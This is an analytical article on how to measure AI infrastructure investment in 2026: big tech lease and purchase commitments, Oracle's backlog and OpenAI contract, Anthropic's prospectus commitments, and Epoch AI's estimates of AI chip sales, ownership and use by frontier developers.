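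| Count | Published | Leases not yet begun, billions of dollars | Purchase commitments, billions of dollars | Whose commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moody's | February 2026 | 662 | Not included | Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle |
| Morgan Stanley, in Axios | August 2026 | 1,100 | 1,700 | The same five for leases; also Nvidia and Broadcom for purchases |
| Bloomberg, in Stanciuc | October 2026 | 1,300 | 1,900 | The same five |

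The lease column is more reliable because it covers the same five companies throughout and uses a figure that each must disclose. Reuters added up the same filings as Morgan Stanley and got $1.09 trillion. Much of the growth comes from Microsoft. Its leases not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in a single fiscal year, according to the financial news service 9fin.

Not all of the leases are for AI. Reuters notes that Amazon's $137 billion in leases includes warehouses, offices, aircraft and vehicles.

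Purchase commitments are much harder to compare. Bloomberg's total covers energy and construction as well as equipment. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), it also includes consumer hardware at Meta and content licensing at Alphabet and Amazon, but excludes existing leases and debt. The October total uses Microsoft's June figure for orders because the company had not updated it. Morgan Stanley counted $707 billion of purchase commitments for Alphabet in the second quarter of 2026. Alphabet also had $85 billion of leases that had not yet begun, for a total of $792 billion. Bloomberg's July count for Alphabet was about $900 billion, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI*. The two counts differ by about $100 billion, probably because they define a commitment differently.

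Morgan Stanley's purchase total probably counts some goods twice, because Nvidia's orders for memory overlap with Microsoft's orders for the chips that contain it. Bloomberg avoids this overlap by leaving out the chipmakers. But if Meta rents capacity from Oracle, Bloomberg's total includes both Meta's payments to Oracle and the rent that Oracle will pay for the building.

Bloomberg's total rose from about $2.4 trillion in July to about $3.2 trillion in October, partly because the October count added a fifth company, Oracle. At the end of May, Oracle had $260 billion of leases that had not yet begun, equal to about a third of the increase.

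### The same building in five figures

A simple example shows how far capex can understate the building boom when companies lease, and how far commitments can overstate it.

Suppose a property developer spends $10 billion on a data center, half in 2026 and half in 2027. A cloud company signs a 20-year operating lease in 2026, at $1 billion a year, and moves in on January 1, 2028. It pays the rent at the end of each year, and its accountants use a 6% interest rate to convert the future rent into a present value.

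| Billions of dollars | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's construction spending | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Cloud company's capex on the building | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leases not yet begun, December 31 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Lease liability, January 1 | 0 | 0 | 11.5 |
| Rent paid during the year | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The cloud company's capex includes none of the building's cost. But an analyst who adds the $20 billion commitment to that year's capex adds an amount twice the building's construction cost and 20 times what the cloud company will pay in any one year. Doing the same in 2027 would count the $20 billion again, because the figure is a running total of commitments rather than the amount newly committed each year.

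The best measure of investment in the building is the $5 billion the developer spends in each of the first two years, which neither number from the cloud company's accounts shows. With a finance lease, the building would count as capex under Microsoft's definition, but only in 2028, after construction had finished.

Oracle's leases run for 15 to 19 years, according to filings that Hudson Labs quotes in *Oracle Has $260B of Data Center Leases Off Its Balance Sheet*. If the rent is even, $260 billion comes to between $14 billion and $17 billion a year. On the same terms, the leases in Bloomberg's $1.3 trillion total would cost between $68 billion and $87 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the capex that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026. This is only a guide to the scale, because actual terms vary a lot (Meta's range from just over one year to 30).

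Headline comparisons can make spending look much larger than it is. FlowingData's *Trillions of dollars in AI spending not in the balance sheet yet* quotes a Wall Street Journal passage that compares some $3 trillion of commitments at nine companies with about $600 billion of capex over the past year. The Journal fairly points out that commitments are growing faster than capex, but a reader could easily and wrongly conclude that real spending is five or six times the reported level.

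Analysts can't use a standard factor to convert lease totals into construction costs, because the ratio varies with the length of the lease. In the example above, each dollar of lease commitment corresponds to 50 cents of construction. At Hyperion, Meta has committed to only four years, so a $12.31 billion commitment corresponds to $27 billion of construction, or about $2.20 for each dollar. Moody's says that US data center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years and that AI is pushing companies toward shorter terms with options to renew. If that continues, the total of leases not yet begun could fall even while construction continued at the same pace.

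### What becomes of a commitment

Some commitments, such as orders for servers, later become capex, so adding today's orders to a forecast of next year's capex counts many of the same servers twice. Contracts to rent cloud capacity usually don't become capex. Companies tend to report both kinds of commitment as a single total.

In October 2026, Meta said it had committed to about $825 billion of future spending, according to *Meta未来支出承诺总额飙升至8250亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. The total combines $355.7 billion of leases that have not yet begun, $454.5 billion of contracts that Meta cannot cancel, and up to $14.7 billion of cloud capacity that it must buy only if the provider fails to sell it to someone else. The same three items came to $435 billion at the end of March, so they almost doubled in six months.

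Meta's March report gives a rough schedule for the payments. Of the $238 billion of contracts Meta then had, about $42 billion was due in the rest of 2026, $48 billion in 2027, and more than 60% after that. The report does not divide the contracts between servers, cloud capacity and consumer devices, so it is impossible to say how much of the $238 billion will become capex.

It is also uncertain whether the companies will pay all of it. Axios points out that they could renegotiate, and that the timing of the whole $3 trillion is unclear. A supplier that depends on one huge customer might well prefer a smaller contract to a lawsuit. But lease totals also leave out some payments that are quite likely, such as those for renewals. Hudson Labs cites a data center lease signed by the developer Hut 8, worth $7 billion for its base term and up to $17.7 billion with renewals. Guarantees of other companies'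 leases are left out too. In June 2026, the chip designer Broadcom arranged for an investor to buy racks of AI chips and lease them to a customer. Broadcom promised to cover the customer's rent if necessary, and could lose up to $29 billion as a result.

Financial supervisors have the most use for these figures but would still need to adjust them. Reuters warns against adding together debt and leases that have not yet begun, because the lease totals are undiscounted sums of payments over many years, while recorded liabilities are present values. Oracle's $260 billion in lease payments, if spread evenly over 17 years and discounted at 6%, would be worth about $160 billion when the leases began.

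That is still more than four times the $38 billion of lease liabilities that Oracle had already recorded. Oracle's borrowings were about 4.4 times its annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization, or 5.7 times with the recorded leases included. Oracle has warned that its leases may outlast the customer contracts that are supposed to pay for them. The rating agency S&P already includes the $260 billion in its forecast of Oracle's debt.

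## Oracle's contract with OpenAI and what a cloud backlog shows

Oracle is leasing so many data centers because customers have promised to rent the computing inside them. The largest known promise is a contract with OpenAI worth about $300 billion. It is part of Oracle's remaining performance obligations (RPO), the value of signed customer contracts that a company has not yet delivered and booked as revenue. Investors usually call this the backlog. Oracle's backlog was $664 billion at the end of August 2026, more than seven times the revenue it expects for its current fiscal year.

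A backlog is better evidence of future AI spending than an announcement, because it excludes most promises that a customer is free to cancel. But it is a poor guide to how much customers will pay in any one year, and it gives almost no information about the computing they will buy.

### What the rule counts

The US accounting standard for revenue, ASC 606, requires a company to disclose the total price of what it has contracted to deliver but hasn't yet delivered, and roughly when it expects to book the revenue. A contract counts only if the company thinks the customer will probably pay. Oracle's management has therefore judged that OpenAI, which spent about $16 billion on computing in 2025, can probably afford a $300 billion contract.

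Companies may leave out of their reported backlog contracts meant to last a year or less and usage charges billed as they arise. They must leave out optional services that a customer hasn't ordered and uncertain amounts that they might later have to reverse. If the customer can cancel without a substantial penalty, the backlog covers only the period before the earliest date the customer could leave.

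That last rule can greatly reduce how much of a contract a supplier can count. SpaceX agreed to supply Anthropic with computing for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, for a total of up to $45 billion, according to the investment site inter.capital. But either side can leave on 90 days' notice. Once the notice clause applies, and assuming there is no exit fee, SpaceX could count only about three months of payments, which is $3.75 billion, or 8% of the $45 billion.

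### From $138 billion to $664 billion

Oracle (2025) reported a backlog of $138 billion in June 2025. Three months later, Oracle reported a backlog of $455 billion. Safra Catz, then its chief executive, said the company had signed four multibillion-dollar contracts with three customers, but did not name the customers in the announcement. If the whole OpenAI contract entered the backlog that quarter, it accounts for nearly all of the $317 billion increase.

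Oracle's backlog was $523 billion by December 2025, $553 billion in March 2026 and $638 billion in June. Oracle (2026) announced a total of $664 billion in September. If OpenAI's contract has not changed, its share of the backlog has fallen from about two-thirds to 45%.

Oracle said in its quarterly filing for February 2026 that it expected to book 12% of its $552.6 billion backlog as revenue within a year, 31% in the two years after that, 35% in the next two, and the rest later.

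| Period | Share of backlog | Billions of dollars | Billions of dollars per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 – February 2027 | 12% | 66.3 | 66.3 |
| March 2027 – February 2029 | 31% | 171.3 | 85.7 |
| March 2029 – February 2031 | 35% | 193.4 | 96.7 |
| After February 2031 | 22% | 121.6 | Not given |

Oracle's headline backlog is more than eight times the $66.3 billion due in the first year. Even that $66.3 billion is not all for AI, because it includes software subscriptions and support that Oracle would have sold anyway. Oracle's total revenue was $67.4 billion in the fiscal year that ended in May 2026.

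Very little of that first-year amount can come from the $300 billion contract, which only begins in 2027. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that the contract would run for about five years. If the payments were equal, they would come to $60 billion a year, or 60% to 70% of what Oracle expects to book annually between March 2027 and February 2031. They will probably start smaller and grow as data centers open.

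The backlog's growth rate is misleading too. In early 2024, Oracle had a backlog of just over $80 billion and expected to record 43% of it, about $34 billion, as revenue within a year. Two years later, the backlog was almost seven times as large, but the amount expected within a year had not quite doubled.

More recently, the part of Oracle's backlog due within a year has grown faster than the total. In August 2025, it was 10% of $455.3 billion, or about $46 billion, according to an Oracle schedule quoted by Constellation Research. Over the next six months, the amount due within a year rose by 46% and the total by 21%. The near-term amount is more useful to a central bank that wants to know how much cloud business is coming soon. It is still a forecast, since Oracle can book the revenue only if its data centers open on time.

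### What the backlog hides

Oracle said in September 2026 that it had delivered more than 300,000 AI chips to its cloud customers since the end of May. It did not say which chips they were, who got them or where they went. It also described demand for "AI Cloud Training and Inferencing Services" as a single category. Inferencing means running a finished model for users. A regulator who wants to know which companies can train the largest models would need separate figures for training and inferencing, but the backlog combines them.

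The backlog doesn't show who pays for the chips either. Oracle's capital spending in fiscal 2026 exceeded the cash from its operations by $23.7 billion, so it has good reason to want customers to pay for the chips. In March 2026, Oracle said that most of the quarter's increase in its backlog came from large AI contracts for which it would not need to raise more money. Some customers pay in advance so that Oracle can buy the chips, and others supply their own.

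When customers prepay, Oracle buys the chips and reports them as its own capex. In the quarter to August 2026, its operations brought in $23 billion of cash, more than its revenue of $19.3 billion, most likely because customers paid in advance. When customers supply the chips, the purchase appears in the accounts of the customer or a leasing company, and Oracle's contract covers only the building, power and services. Chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data center's cost, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). A customer that supplies its own might therefore add only about a fifth as much to Oracle's backlog for the same amount of computing.

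Analysts can't convert a backlog into computing capacity without knowing which kind of contract it contains. For example, if more customers supplied their own chips, the backlog could grow more slowly even as construction sped up.

### Announced and binding sums

Until 2026, outsiders learned about contracts like these mainly from the sellers. Two companies that develop frontier models have since published share prospectuses, which must include audited annual accounts. SpaceX, which owns xAI, published one before it listed in June. Anthropic published its own on October 26 and listed in November, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*.

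Journalists and analysts drew very different totals for Anthropic's spending commitments from the versions of its prospectus. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reported $518 billion from a September draft. In the week of the public filing, Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported up to $567 billion, Tully counted $630 billion, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, estimated roughly $800 billion. Anthropic amended the document a week later, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, reported a total of $895.4 billion. New contracts may explain some of the increase, but the totals also cover different things. Tully's is the value of seven contracts, while the $895.4 billion includes commitments of every kind.

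They also differ over how much is binding. Tully reports that Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of the $630 billion ($441 billion), even if it never uses the capacity. Cape Fear Advisors start from the larger total and identify $213.8 billion that one side can still terminate or that depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing. That leaves about $682 billion. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, counts only the minimum payments to the three largest cloud suppliers. Google is due $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion.

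Anthropic owes those minimums whether or not it uses the computing. But it pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, and some of its other suppliers may fail to deliver it. Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a smaller cloud company, includes $34.9 billion that lapses if Lambda fails to secure a lease on its facility. Another supplier, Nscale, has promised only to make its best efforts to obtain financing. Anthropic warns investors that contracted capacity could be "delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered".

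Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion of the $895.4 billion, or about 8%, in the year to September 2027. Only $4.3 billion of that is conditional or terminable. Because nearly all of the doubtful money is due later, an economist forecasting next year's spending can mostly ignore the argument over what is binding, but a lender to Lambda has to consider it.

### How much the cloud companies depend on two developers

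Cape Fear Advisors point out in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Anthropic's largest deals appear in its suppliers' filings only inside totals. Microsoft has partly separated out its business with OpenAI. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of a $625 billion commercial backlog. But all frontier developers together brought in a little over 10% of Microsoft's cloud revenue in fiscal 2026. The dates and categories don't match exactly, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Microsoft depends on OpenAI much more for its future business than for its current sales.

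SpaceX's accounts show that an unnamed "Customer B" provided $5.03 billion, or 34.5%, of its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic reported $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the same quarter, without naming the supplier. Bloomberg reported that Customer B is Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors note the match but are more cautious, because neither company has confirmed that Anthropic is the customer. Bloomberg is probably right, since Anthropic is also known to rent from SpaceX on short notice, though the similar sums would be weak evidence alone.

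If so, the figures put an upper limit on the share of revenue that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, gets from Anthropic. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were $9.9 billion in the quarter, which leaves $4.9 billion for all suppliers other than SpaceX. AWS's revenue was about $42 billion a quarter in mid-2026, so even if Amazon had received the whole $4.9 billion, Anthropic would have provided no more than about 12% of AWS's revenue. Without the Bloomberg identification, the limit rises to 23%.

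This calculation covers only what Anthropic buys. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), so the cloud companies may also earn money from businesses that come to them for Anthropic's models. Two careful analysts could reach quite different answers about how much of that money to attribute to Anthropic, because it is partly a matter of definition.

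### Suppliers that invest in their customers

Some of the money behind these contracts comes from the suppliers themselves. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) shows that some of Anthropic's shareholders and lenders also sell it computing. Critics call such deals circular because a supplier's investment can come back as sales, as in the invented chain of payments at the start.

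Amazon put $8.0 billion into Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. According to Cape Fear Advisors, Amazon also has an option to invest up to $5.0 billion more and has offered a credit line that becomes available as Amazon delivers computing capacity. The notes and the option total $13.0 billion, about an eighth of the minimum that Anthropic owes Amazon. Unless the credit line is very large, most of that minimum will have to come from Anthropic's customers and other investors.

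Nvidia's deal with OpenAI looked more circular. In September 2025, the two companies announced a nonbinding letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In February 2026, Nvidia put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that the full $100 billion was unlikely. Counting the announced $100 billion as investment would have overstated the amount by $70 billion.

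In October 2025, the rival chipmaker AMD offered OpenAI shares instead of cash. OpenAI can buy up to 160 million of them for a cent each if it deploys enough AMD chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. This works much like a discount, so AMD's sales figures could overstate what the chips cost OpenAI.

Other deals can bypass the cloud companies' backlogs. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a reported debt deal of about $36 billion in June 2026, in which a special purpose vehicle would buy Google's AI chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would support the value of the safer debt, and this is probably the arrangement on which it could lose up to $29 billion. A lease like this adds to Anthropic's commitments but not necessarily to any cloud company's RPO, even though the chips are used for the same work.

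Chips bought through circular financing still exist and somebody has paid for them, so a statistician measuring investment can mostly ignore where the money came from. Financial supervisors have more reason to worry, because a supplier that invests in its customer could lose both the investment and the sales if the customer fails.

A backlog also doesn't reliably show cancellations. Bloomberg reported in March 2026 that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped a planned expansion of their data center in Abilene, Texas. Oracle disputed the coverage and said it had leased the capacity it needed to meet its commitments to OpenAI. The RPO figures couldn't settle the matter, because Oracle doesn't break them down by site and new contracts could easily conceal a canceled one. The total rose by $85 billion in the following quarter.

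### What the developers' own accounts added

Anthropic's prospectus shows how much a frontier developer actually spends on computing, which no backlog does. Zinner reports that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about $9 billion in the first half of 2026, or 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue. Its capex was only $482 million, so an analyst who looked for Anthropic's investment in its cash flow statement would have found a sum equal to about a twentieth of its spending on computing.

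Anthropic then spent more on computing in the third quarter alone than in the first half. This spending rose from 48 cents per dollar of revenue in the second quarter to 58 cents in the third. Some of the increase in spending reflected higher prices. Anthropic said its $5.0 billion of short-term computing cost significantly more than comparable capacity under long contracts, so its capacity probably grew more slowly than its spending.

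The prospectus also shows that funding rounds are a poor measure of investment. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. The company's net loss isn't a guide to its spending either. Nolan reports a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes, and its operating loss was $693 million.

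Anthropic's capex may not stay small. Tully reports that the company has started buying chips for dedicated data centers that others operate. Cape Fear Advisors describe the chips in the same program as leased, which might keep much of the cost out of capex.

The accounts also give some idea of whether Anthropic can pay. The $69.8 billion due in the year to September 2027 is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, also points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. But Anthropic's cash would cover that amount even without the money from its listing. The larger risk is in later years, when most of the commitments fall due.

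OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. According to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, it filed a draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026, so the SEC can read it but the public can't. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company would not rush to go public (Estrada, 2026, *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*).

By December, OpenAI had moved its expected listing to the first half of 2027. It had also cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). At $60 billion a year, $20 billion would pay for four months of the Oracle contract. Oracle may have good reason to think OpenAI will probably pay, but outsiders can't check that judgment against audited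 accounts until the prospectus appears.

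## Epoch AI's count of AI chips, their owners and their users

Company accounts show what AI developers and cloud companies pay, but not how many chips they have. Epoch AI, which also studied what Microsoft's capital spending buys, works out the number of chips by starting with the companies that sell them. In 2026 it released three linked datasets, covering the chips sold, the companies that own them and the frontier developers that use them.

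Epoch AI's world total for AI chips is probably right to within about 20%. Its estimates become less accurate as they get closer to what a regulator would want to know. For two of the five developers in the newest dataset, the top of the estimated range is more than two and a half times the bottom.

### From revenue to chips

Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the computing speed of the world's AI chips. It rarely says how many it has sold, but it reports revenue every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the sales data starts with Nvidia's data center revenue from computing ($111.0 billion in the nine months to October 2025), excluding networking. It then subtracts 1% to 5% for software and cloud services, splits the rest among chip models using executives' remarks on earnings calls, and divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price to estimate how many were sold.

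The third quarter of 2025 is the last complete one in the table that Epoch AI published. It implies that Nvidia sold about $23.3 billion of B300s, then its newest chip. At $43,000 each, that is 541,000 chips. But the average price could have been anywhere from $38,000 to $49,000, and at those prices the same revenue would mean 612,000 chips or 475,000. The published range is 461,000 to 638,000, so most of the uncertainty comes from the price. (The range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of a simulation that draws each uncertain input at random many times.)

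Prices are hard to pin down because large customers negotiate their own, and because Nvidia sells some chips alone and others inside complete servers.

The last step is to convert the chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing speed. An H100 can perform up to 1,979 trillion operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format common in AI. A B300 is about 2.5 times as fast, so 541,000 of them equal 1.37 million H100s, with a range of 1.16 million to 1.61 million.

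| Chip designer, third quarter of 2025 | Chips, thousands | Millions of H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1,032 | 2.37 | 2.02–2.79 |
| Google | 781 | 0.80 | 0.58–1.04 |
| Amazon | 575 | 0.39 | None given |
| AMD | 114 | 0.20 | 0.13–0.29 |
| Huawei | 200 | 0.13 | 0.11–0.16 |
| **Total** | **2,702** | **3.89** | |

Google was fairly close to Nvidia in number of chips in this quarter, although Nvidia's chips had three times the speed. Each designer's range runs from the sum of its models' low estimates to the sum of their high estimates, so it is probably a little too wide. If Nvidia sold fewer B300s than estimated, for example, it probably sold more of something else. Amazon's row predates a correction that cut the estimate by almost half, which would bring the total down to about 3.7 million.

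### Chips with no market price

Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and kept all of them until 2026, so there were no sales to count. But Google pays Broadcom to get the chips made, and Broadcom reports its revenue from AI chips, which was about $20 billion in its 2025 fiscal year. Broadcom said that custom processors made up roughly 65% of this, or $13 billion. Epoch AI attributes about $12 billion of the $13 billion to Google, relying partly on analysts' estimates of who Broadcom's customers are.

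Nobody publishes the price of a TPU, so the model estimates it from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's profit margin. If a TPU costs $5,000 to make and Broadcom's gross margin is 60%, the price is $5,000 ÷ (1 − 0.6), or $12,500. At a margin of 50% it would be $10,000, and at 65% about $14,300. Both of those margins are plausible, and the lower one implies over 40% more chips than the higher. For the newest TPU in 2025, the model's median price was $12,000, while one semiconductor research firm's estimate was $8,000, which would imply 50% more chips.

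Huawei's chips are even harder to count, because there is no usable revenue figure and outside analysts disagree. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis projected about 805,000 Ascend AI chips, the brokerage Bernstein expected 700,000, and the US Commerce Department's figure was 200,000. Epoch AI uses an estimate of about 800,000, mainly because SemiAnalysis explained its estimate in more detail. It suspects that the department counted only chips made entirely in China.

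That may be right, but the published range for Huawei in 2025, 450,000 to 620,000 H100-equivalents, doesn't reflect the disagreement. Even if all 200,000 chips in the Commerce Department's figure were Huawei's better model, they would equal only about 155,000 H100s. The notes to the table do warn readers not to take Huawei's ranges "too literally".

Chips from Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, are much easier to count because its annual report gives the number sold (117,436 in 2025). Dividing revenue by that number gives the average price, so the price doesn't have to be estimated first. If Nvidia also published its unit sales, most of the guesswork about prices would be unnecessary.

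### What an H100-equivalent leaves out

The conversion uses only each chip's maximum rated speed. As Epoch AI acknowledges, chips also differ in how much memory they have, how quickly they move data and how reliable their software is. The conversion works best for training, where computing speed is usually the limit, and is less reliable for serving users, where a chip may spend much of its time waiting for data.

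The H20, a weakened chip that Nvidia designed for China, counts as only 15% of an H100 by this measure. It sold for about $12,000, nearly half the price of an H100. Chinese buyers had few alternatives, which would explain part of the price, but they probably also found the chip more useful than 15% of an H100.

The count also depends on the numerical precision at which chips are compared. *Leading AI companies have hundreds of thousands of cutting-edge AI chips* (You and Owen, 2024), an earlier count by the same organization, compared chips by their speed on 16-bit operations. The switch to 8-bit operations doesn't change how many chips compare with the H100, because they double their speed at the lower precision, as the H100 does. Cambricon's main chip speeds up by less, so on its reported specifications it would be worth about 0.35 of an H100 at 16 bits and 0.26 at 8 bits. Anyone comparing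 counts from different years should check which precision each count uses.

### Who owns the chips

Nvidia doesn't name its largest customers, but it does say roughly how much they buy as a group. For most quarters of 2025, it said that large cloud providers made up about half of its data center revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the ownership data interprets these as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia said that its top five such customers, now including Meta, accounted for slightly over half. Because the percentage hardly changed when Meta was added, the other four companies' share must have fallen.

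Analysts' estimates help divide that half between the companies. Bloomberg's analysts put Microsoft at 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through January 2025 and Meta at 9.3%. Epoch AI averages such estimates and converts them to shares of data center revenue, which gives 21% for Microsoft and 11% for Meta.

Most of these estimates are from 2024 or early 2025, so the model updates them using capital spending. If Meta's share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than the year before, which is implausible for a company racing to build AI data centers. The model therefore raises Meta's share to about 13%. Hyperscalers also pay less per chip than other customers, so they get 3% to 6% more chips than their share of revenue implies. In the third quarter of 2025, a 13% share would have given Meta about 320,000 H100-equivalents, and an 11%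 share about 270,000.

CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, discloses enough to be counted more directly. In 2024 it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of power capacity, or about 1,470 watts per chip. It reported only power for 2025, so the model converts the new megawatts into chips, allowing for the higher power draw of newer models. The result implies revenue of $4.93 billion for the year, and CoreWeave actually reported $5.1 billion. (The calculation assumes rental prices and how busy the chips were, so it is a helpful check but not a strict one.)

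"Owner" here means the company that controls the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that some data centers have outside investors, as Meta's Hyperion will, and warns against using the figures for financial analysis. This definition seems right for tracking who has computing power, because the chip count doesn't depend on how Meta accounts for the building.

By the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, up from 63% in early 2024. They owned about 60% of Nvidia's chips. Their overall share is higher because Google and Amazon also own all of the chips they design for themselves. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google alone owns about a quarter of the world total, and that all Chinese companies together own just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing that they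 rent abroad.

Chip ownership will get harder to assign. Anthropic has ordered $21 billion of TPUs through Broadcom and may take 10% to 20% of the TPUs that Broadcom makes in 2026, so analysts can no longer assume that Google owns every TPU.

### Who uses them

Most frontier developers own few chips, so the ownership data can't show how much computing they have. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates this in two ways. For developers inside a larger company, it starts with the parent's chips and estimates what fraction the developer gets. For the others, it starts with the electrical capacity of the data centers they use.

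Meta shows how the error grows under the first approach.

| Step | Median, millions of H100-equivalents | Range | Top of range divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300s sold by Nvidia, third quarter of 2025 | 1.37 | 1.16–1.61 | 1.4 |
| Nvidia chips owned by Meta, end of 2025 | 1.84 | 1.42–2.37 | 1.7 |
| All chips owned by Meta | 2.31 | 1.87–2.84 | 1.5 |
| Chips that Meta had running | 1.72 | 1.31–2.29 | 1.7 |
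| Chips used by Meta's frontier AI division | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 2.7 |

The range narrows when Meta's AMD chips are added, because the model treats the errors in the two counts as independent, so they partly cancel. This treatment is a simplification, according to the documentation. The range widens again because chips take between about six weeks and six months to go into operation after they are sold, and nobody publishes the actual delay.

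The last step relies on by far the biggest assumption. Meta uses many of its chips to choose the posts and advertisements that people see, and it doesn't say how many are left for its frontier division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Epoch AI assumes that the division gets between 33% and 80% of Meta's chips, based on a few remarks by executives and analysts. It calls this choice "vibe-sy", and more data on chip sales would not improve it.

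Google has disclosed a little more. Its finance chief said that about half of its computing for machine learning went to its cloud business in 2025, although it isn't clear whether that meant half of the power, the money or the speed. Some of the cloud half runs Google DeepMind's own Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind uses 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the rest, both largely guesses, which makes 46% overall. Google had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents running, so DeepMind's estimated share is about 1.6 million.

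OpenAI's computing capacity is easier to estimate because the company has published its power capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch assumes that OpenAI added chips in the same proportions as Nvidia sold them, and divides the power capacity by the power each type of chip draws. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other computing equipment. A B200 in Nvidia's standard rack needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s. This gives an estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI.

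For Anthropic, the main evidence is an OpenAI memo to investors, which put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an obvious interest in making its lead look large, and it probably knew less about Anthropic's capacity than its own. By the memo's figures, Anthropic had about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, but Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Both could be true if Anthropic's capacity grew mostly late in the year, or if it paid less for computing because it used more of Amazon's and Google's chips.

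The newest figures are in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published on September 9.

| Developer | Used at the end of 2025, thousands of H100-equivalents | Range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | Google's chips and an estimated share |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | OpenAI's estimate of its power |
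| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 | Meta's chips and an estimated share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615 | 551–700 | Company statements about two sites |

The documentation gives a slightly higher median for SpaceXAI, 635,000. The estimates in the table aren't precise enough to rank OpenAI and DeepMind by how much computing they had.

### A minority of the world's compute

These five medians add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million, of which perhaps 12 million to 16 million were running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). In that May article, Epoch AI concluded that the five developers probably used less than half of the total. The September medians are consistent with that conclusion, since 6.1 million is 38% of 16 million.

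The five developers' share of running chips depends on how long chips take to install. If the delay is closer to six months, only 12 million chips were running, but Google and Meta would also have had fewer in use. Recalculating their divisions' shares brings the five developers down to about 5.6 million chips, or 47%. The count also leaves out chips that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. These could add as much as a quarter to OpenAI's total, which would bring the five to about half. Their share is most likely less than half, but it could be higher.

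The rest goes to cloud customers, advertising and recommendation systems, smaller developers, and models for fields such as biology and robotics. Counting all AI chip sales as investment in frontier AI would therefore probably overstate that investment by a factor of two or more.

That share may not remain a minority, because OpenAI quadrupled its computing speed in 2025 while the world total tripled. Individual figures are already out of date. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's first large data center, about 280,000 H100-equivalents that the table lists under SpaceXAI.

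### Testing the count

Companies occasionally say how many chips they have shipped, which allows a direct test of Epoch's count. In late 2025, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100) and 6 million chips of the newer Blackwell generation (which includes the B300) through October, excluding China. Each Blackwell chip contains two pieces of silicon and Huang counted both, so his 6 million is 3 million chips as most people count them.

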